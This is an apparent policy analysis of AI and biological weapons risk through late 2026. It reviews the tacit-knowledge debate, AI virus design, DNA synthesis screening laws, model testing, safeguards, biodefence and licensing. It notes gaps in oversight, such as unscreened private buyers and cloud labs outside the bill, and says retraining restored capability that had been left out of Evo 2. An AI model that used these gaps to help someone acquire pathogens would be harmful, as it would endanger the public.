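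Automation hasn't replaced a skilled person's oversight of a long project. According to Transformer, cloud labs were starting to reduce the need for hands-on knowledge in early 2026, but much bioengineering still involved too many complex steps to automate fully. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warned that AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) might soon coordinate biological design tools and cloud labs for a user. Agents could already choose and operate some of these tools, but the Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) presents the risk of such coordination as a preliminary concern drawn from conversations with experts.

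The missing evidence is a trial that gives beginners both a chatbot and an automated lab. No public study seems to have done this.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much automation matters depends partly on how much of a barrier tacit knowledge was. Brent and McKelvey deny that making a biological weapon requires skills that people can't put into words. They reviewed efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens and concluded that text can convey the work. They judged that three AI models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through recreating a known human virus. They added that the usual tests don't measure the help models give to people who are already skilled.

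Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a guest on the CNAS panel, takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. "De-skilling" is the idea that new technology removes the need for expertise, and she notes that people have predicted it with each major advance in biotechnology since the 1980s. Her main counterexample is a Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan. Its staff received detailed protocols and samples from the institute that designed the weapon, but needed five years and a visit from the designers to produce it.

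Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes the claim that text is enough, arguing that tips people can write down are only one kind of tacit knowledge. Some skills are unconscious, so the people who have them can't explain them, and some belong to a team and are lost when it splits up. She also argues that beginners can't tell whether a chatbot's advice is right, and that even correct advice needs adapting to local equipment and conditions.

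A defender of Brent and McKelvey's view could answer that the Soviet plant was trying to make a weapon for a state, while a terrorist group might attempt something much smaller. The plant's staff also had a fixed set of documents, whereas a chatbot can respond when something goes wrong. And o3's score suggests that some of what experts call tacit knowledge is a large number of facts that few people can hold in mind at once.

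In the laboratory trial, more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, and the AI group was no better than the control group at identifying the right materials. Tacit knowledge seems to be a weak barrier to some tasks and a strong one to others, so neither side's general claim holds.

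Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's strongest point is that an agent made in a laboratory is not yet a weapon, and that producing, stabilising and spreading it each require different skills. Brent and McKelvey's example stops at recovering a virus, and the trial also stopped there. There is almost no public evidence on whether AI helps with the later stages.

### Genetic susceptibility to disease

There is no good public evidence on how far AI has advanced the third capability, research on genetic susceptibility that might make targeted weapons possible. No benchmark or trial seems to measure it, and a government making progress would have strong reasons to keep that secret.

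The nearest evidence is indirect. In 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed biological design tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. They reported that the severity and transmissibility of a virus often depend on several of its features at once, and on how those features interact with the host. This suggests that a weapon that selectively harms certain human populations would be difficult to design, but the committee did not test this. It studied the design of molecules, modified pathogens and new viruses.

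### Precision engineering of viruses

The National Academies' committee found that AI tools could design simple biological molecules, potentially including toxins, but could not design a virus from scratch. The tools were also poor at predicting how a change to an existing virus would affect its ability to spread or cause disease.

The main obstacle was a lack of data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on several hundred thousand structures that scientists had measured over decades. No comparable dataset links the genomes of viruses to their behaviour. Researchers had shared more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but had measured the relevant traits for only a small fraction of them.

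Gene therapy is a useful test of precision, because its researchers have unusually good data and want to steer harmless viruses towards particular cells. The National Academies found that even these researchers had to generate many candidate designs and narrow them down through repeated experiments. The committee concluded that better AI design would not remove the bottleneck of physically making and testing the designs.

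Later in 2025, researchers used Evo and Evo 2, AI models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to Chan and colleagues, 16 of the phages worked in the laboratory. This made part of the committee's assessment out of date, because the committee had described designing working viruses as beyond existing tools.

It was a smaller step towards a weapon than it may sound. The researchers based their designs on a small, known phage, and phages infect bacteria, not people. Later work found that viable phages designed with Evo 2 stayed close to known sequences. A dangerous human virus would also have to replicate in people, spread between them and withstand their immune systems. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown that it worked. Few people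 would publish such a study, so its absence is less reassuring than it would be in another field.

Access to design tools is very open. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 biological AI tools and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the ability the model lost as a result.

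### Amodei's forecast at three years

The three years covered by Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. The part about models' knowledge has held up fairly well. By 2026, models had outscored virologists on difficult practical questions, and Anthropic was treating its leading models as able to help with known weapons. Amodei runs Anthropic, however, so that decision does not independently confirm his forecast.

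His prediction that many more people would be able to carry out a large attack has much less support. The one large laboratory trial found no significant benefit for beginners, although it ended almost a year before the deadline and tested older models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a much smaller group than the forecast implied.

The absence of a known AI-enabled attack doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because the forecast was conditional on a lack of safeguards and developers introduced some. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Anthropic's current arrangement, in which the public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

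In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording doesn't establish what the scientists intended. Because they were scientists, the case is closer to the worry about AI helping people who already have skills than to Amodei's warning about people who don't.

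## The report's recommendations and what was done about them

Drexel and Withers recommended four measures for immediate use and suggested a fifth, licensing, only for the long term and only if dangerous capabilities began to appear. The US government has made the clearest progress on DNA synthesis screening, which does not regulate AI.

### Screening by DNA makers and cloud labs

Screening addresses the concern Drexel and Withers ranked highest, which is that nonstate groups might acquire a biological agent. Suppliers compare each requested sequence with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and this check works the same way whether the customer got advice from a chatbot or a textbook.

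The United States already had a screening rule when CNAS published the report. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had called for one, and the White House issued it in April 2024. The rule was a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. Funded researchers had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the rule, though suppliers largely attested to their own compliance.

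Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In May, he signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also called for a strategy to cover buyers without federal funding, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The article notes that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan also endorsed screening. The August deadline passed without a new framework.

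The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, analysed it a week later. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded researchers must now buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will test the screening systems instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. Except for limited offline use, benchtop machines must refuse jobs that an approved system has not authorised. Violations can bar a researcher from federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

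王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives the reactions of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only newly made benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in use, but doesn't require them to.

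The larger gap is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Some suppliers may screen all customers for convenience, but NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy, and only Congress can require screening across the whole market.

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do that. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to customers in the United States, including foreign sellers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and courts could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company. A shared system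 would help suppliers detect suspicious patterns across their orders without exposing customers' information.

Neither this bill nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197, seems to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, and the House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and NTI was already urging supporters to merge the two and aim to have the result enacted early in the next Congress. The screening bill that has moved furthest, which crossed to the Senate in July according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, is much weaker. It supports voluntary standards, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as strengthening biosecurity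 "without regulation".

Progress in Congress has been slow despite support for mandatory screening from experts and industry. Scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for it in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation because firms that screen orders currently compete with firms that don't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cites this industry support as a source of political momentum but warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

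One objection to compulsory screening is that it would delay harmless research. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill partly answers this by allowing faster review for established institutions and exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. A harder problem is that AI might design something dangerous that is on no list. The federal government regulates only 63 agents and toxins, and CSIS cautioned that a design tool might create another, according to BABL AI's *AI Report Warns Falling Barriers Could Put Bioterrorism Within Reach*. The bill would let officials add sequences to the list quickly, and would fund research on predicting what a sequence does instead of only checking whether it resembles a known threat. Even if that research fails, screening would make known agents harder to obtain, and a group with little expertise is more likely to choose those.

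Cloud labs have received much less attention than DNA makers, although Drexel and Withers named both. The Senate bill covers sellers of DNA and synthesis machines, so a lab that only runs customers' experiments would fall outside it. At the CNAS panel in August 2024, Anita Cicero said that people might use automated or remotely operated labs to try to make a new pathogen by trial and error, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024). Long projects still need skilled oversight, so leaving cloud labs out of the bill probably matters less now than it will if automation improves.

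### Testing foundation models

Drexel and Withers recommended regular, rigorous tests of AI models, covering the full bioweapons lifecycle from acquiring an agent to using it. Such tests can show a developer or a government when to add safeguards, though they don't make a model safer by themselves. They would also show whether chatbots were getting better at giving experimental instructions, the first of the four capabilities the report identified.

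The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), relies heavily on companies' cooperation. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Withers returned to this problem in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report written with Egan and Michaels. It argued that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the government already faced hurdles and would probably prove insufficient as transparency became more costly for the companies. It called for more money for CAISI and a formal role for it as the government's lead agency on AI risks.

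Current tests leave out much of a weapon's lifecycle, because the main benchmarks and the largest laboratory trial don't cover producing, stabilising or spreading one. Biological design tools get even less scrutiny. CSIS wanted CAISI to lead evaluations of the most advanced tools, but in 2026 a group of researchers still warned that developers often release biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments", according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*.

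One reasonable objection to testing the whole lifecycle is that nobody can ethically stage a realistic trial of the last steps, and a detailed account of the results might itself help an attacker. Testers can use harmless substitutes for some of the work, and government specialists can do the most sensitive parts in secret. The need for such specialists is also a reason not to leave testing to the companies, which Egan and colleagues think lack the necessary national security expertise. But outsiders can't check secret tests, so the public would have to take the government's word on whether there is a danger.

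### Technical safeguards

Drexel and Withers recommended investing in three kinds of safeguards for foundation models. Better guardrails on cloud access would help developers that keep a model on their own servers, where they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Unlearning would remove hazardous knowledge from a model after training. New approaches to "information hazards" would keep some of that knowledge out of the training data. All three address the concern that a model's safeguards might fail and let a malicious user obtain dangerous information.

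Of the report's recommendations, developers have acted most on guarded access, as with Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic has also kept protein design and other research biology capabilities out of general access in its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. Guarded access can't protect a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw the copies.

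Unlearning and data limits are more attractive for downloadable models, since the safeguard is part of the model itself. But users can retrain such a model, as researchers did to restore some of what Evo 2's developers had left out. Retraining could also restore material that a model had unlearned. These methods may therefore only delay a capable attacker, although a delay could be useful against people with little expertise.

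The obvious way to make retraining harder is to restrict the data. In 2026 more than 100 researchers endorsed a framework that would treat a narrow band of biological data somewhat like sensitive health records. It mainly covers datasets that link viruses' genes to traits such as how easily they spread or escape immunity. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote it, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post the data where others can download it anonymously. Some developers already leave out viral data voluntarily. Pannu said they were making their "best guess", because no expert-backed guidance identified which data posed meaningful risks.

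Critics can object that open data has sped up biology and that restrictions would slow the search for vaccines as well as weapons. Under the framework, most data would stay open and governments would regularly reassess any limits. The proposal has a good chance of making a difference because the National Academies found that a shortage of such data was the main obstacle to designing viruses with AI. Restrictions could keep new datasets from spreading but couldn't recall published ones, so governments would have to decide before researchers collect much more data. The Trump administration's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, makes the decision more urgent because it aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets.

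### Flexible biodefence

The fourth recommendation was for the government to invest more in agile, flexible biodefence. Vaccine methods that scientists can quickly adapt and surveillance systems that detect unfamiliar illnesses help against many diseases, whereas a stockpile for one disease is useless against another. This recommendation addresses Drexel and Withers's least controversial finding, that American defences could not cope with a large outbreak. It is also the only one of the five that would clearly limit the harm from a laboratory accident or a natural pandemic.

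The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense proposed the original Apollo Program for Biodefense in 2021 as a national effort to develop better vaccines, tests and disease surveillance. AI strengthens the case for flexibility. The Atlantic Council's July 2026 update adds that biological design tools could "ultimately engineer molecules that never existed in nature", and countermeasures for those could not be stockpiled in advance. AI can also help defenders, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that this deserves at least as much attention as the threat.

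American policy has moved largely in the other direction. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the main public health agencies, announced that it would cut its staff from about 82,000 to 62,000. In August it said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The department argued that other vaccine technologies were safer and worked against a broader range of strains. But mRNA vaccines are unusually quick to redesign for a new virus, which is the kind of flexibility Drexel and Withers wanted.

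By 2026 specialists were asking the government to repair its biological defences before improving them. One working group, in a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026), wanted to "reverse the decline of the biodefense enterprise", partly by creating a White House office with authority over biodefence budgets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) went further, calling the country's biosecurity governance "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat.

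Preparedness also helps with natural outbreaks, which will happen anyway. This weakens the argument against spending more, which is that preparedness costs a lot every year and an attack may never come. Gronvall made a similar point about the new screening rules, which she considered necessary but only one of many tools. She wanted more resources for vaccines and hospital preparedness whether the next pandemic was natural or deliberate.

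### Licensing, if dangerous capabilities appear

The licensing Drexel and Withers had in mind would require developers of a narrow set of biological design tools to get permission before releasing them, perhaps after safety tests. It is meant to address their more speculative concerns about targeted weapons and viruses optimised for harm. No American licensing scheme for these tools seems to have followed.

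In April 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had argued for waiting before regulating. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* points out that experts warned in 2023 that chatbots would make bioterrorism much easier, and that some called for a ban on open-source language models. RAND and OpenAI then found that the models they tested gave would-be attackers little or no help. ITIF concluded that early regulation would have stifled innovation without solving the underlying biosecurity problem, and preferred policies that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

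Much of ITIF's argument has held up. A ban on the open models of 2023 would have done a lot of harm to prevent a danger that nobody had demonstrated, and DNA synthesis screening is the kind of technology-neutral policy ITIF favoured. But ITIF drew too confident a conclusion from such small studies, which could not show how risky later models would be. Anthropic's 2026 judgment of Mythos 5 was much less reassuring. ITIF's argument was also about language models, so it is a weaker case against rules for design tools.

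Conditional licensing partly addresses ITIF's objection, because it places no burden on developers until there is evidence of danger. The National Academies' 2025 review prompted discussion of a similar "if-then" approach. The series of posts that includes *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026) examines that approach. The condition has to be specific enough for somebody to recognise when it has been met, and the one Drexel and Withers proposed was too vague for that.

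A more serious difficulty is that licensing may come too late. If a university publishes a design tool for anyone to download, and tests a year later show that it has a dangerous ability, a new licensing law could stop the university from releasing a more powerful version, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. Licensing every tool now would avoid this problem but burden many harmless ones.

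Under tiered access, developers would leave most tools open and give the riskiest ones only to users who could show a legitimate purpose. This compromise can begin before anyone proves that a tool is catastrophic, and it requires less of developers than licensing every tool. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) puts access controls first among the measures it discusses. Somebody still has to decide which tools are risky and which users are legitimate, and being either too strict or too lax would do some harm.

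### How expert advice moved

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* shows how Withers's advice had developed by late 2025. It covers AI risks in general and still aims to avoid burdensome rules, but it calls a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many risks because effective safeguards take time to develop. It also warns that a disaster could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

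Egan and colleagues asked officials to plan for mandatory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed, and to write contingency plans for particular risks so that the government could act quickly. Preparing in advance keeps the conditional approach of 2024 but reduces the time lost once evidence arrives. Officials would still have to judge when voluntary arrangements had failed.

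RAND's advice in August 2026 was broader and more immediate. Its lead author was Steph Guerra, who had sat on the CNAS panel two years earlier as an adviser at the AI Safety Institute. Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but RAND still recommended nine measures to control access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse early and deter attackers. Each layer might catch what another misses. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attack has less appeal if the target can contain it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds a strategy on that idea. Such deterrence would probably influence a state more than an apocalyptic group, although preparedness would save lives in either case.

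The clearest change from 2024 concerns biological tools and data. Drexel and Withers would have delayed licensing until dangerous capabilities began to appear, whereas RAND wanted tiered access to the most easily misused datasets before most thresholds had been crossed. Guerra was less worried about pharmaceutical companies, which already restrict their proprietary data, than about open tools and data from universities and research institutes. Those institutions would have to start checking users of material they have usually shared freely. Guerra accepted that most of it is open for good reason, to help scientists make discoveries and save lives.
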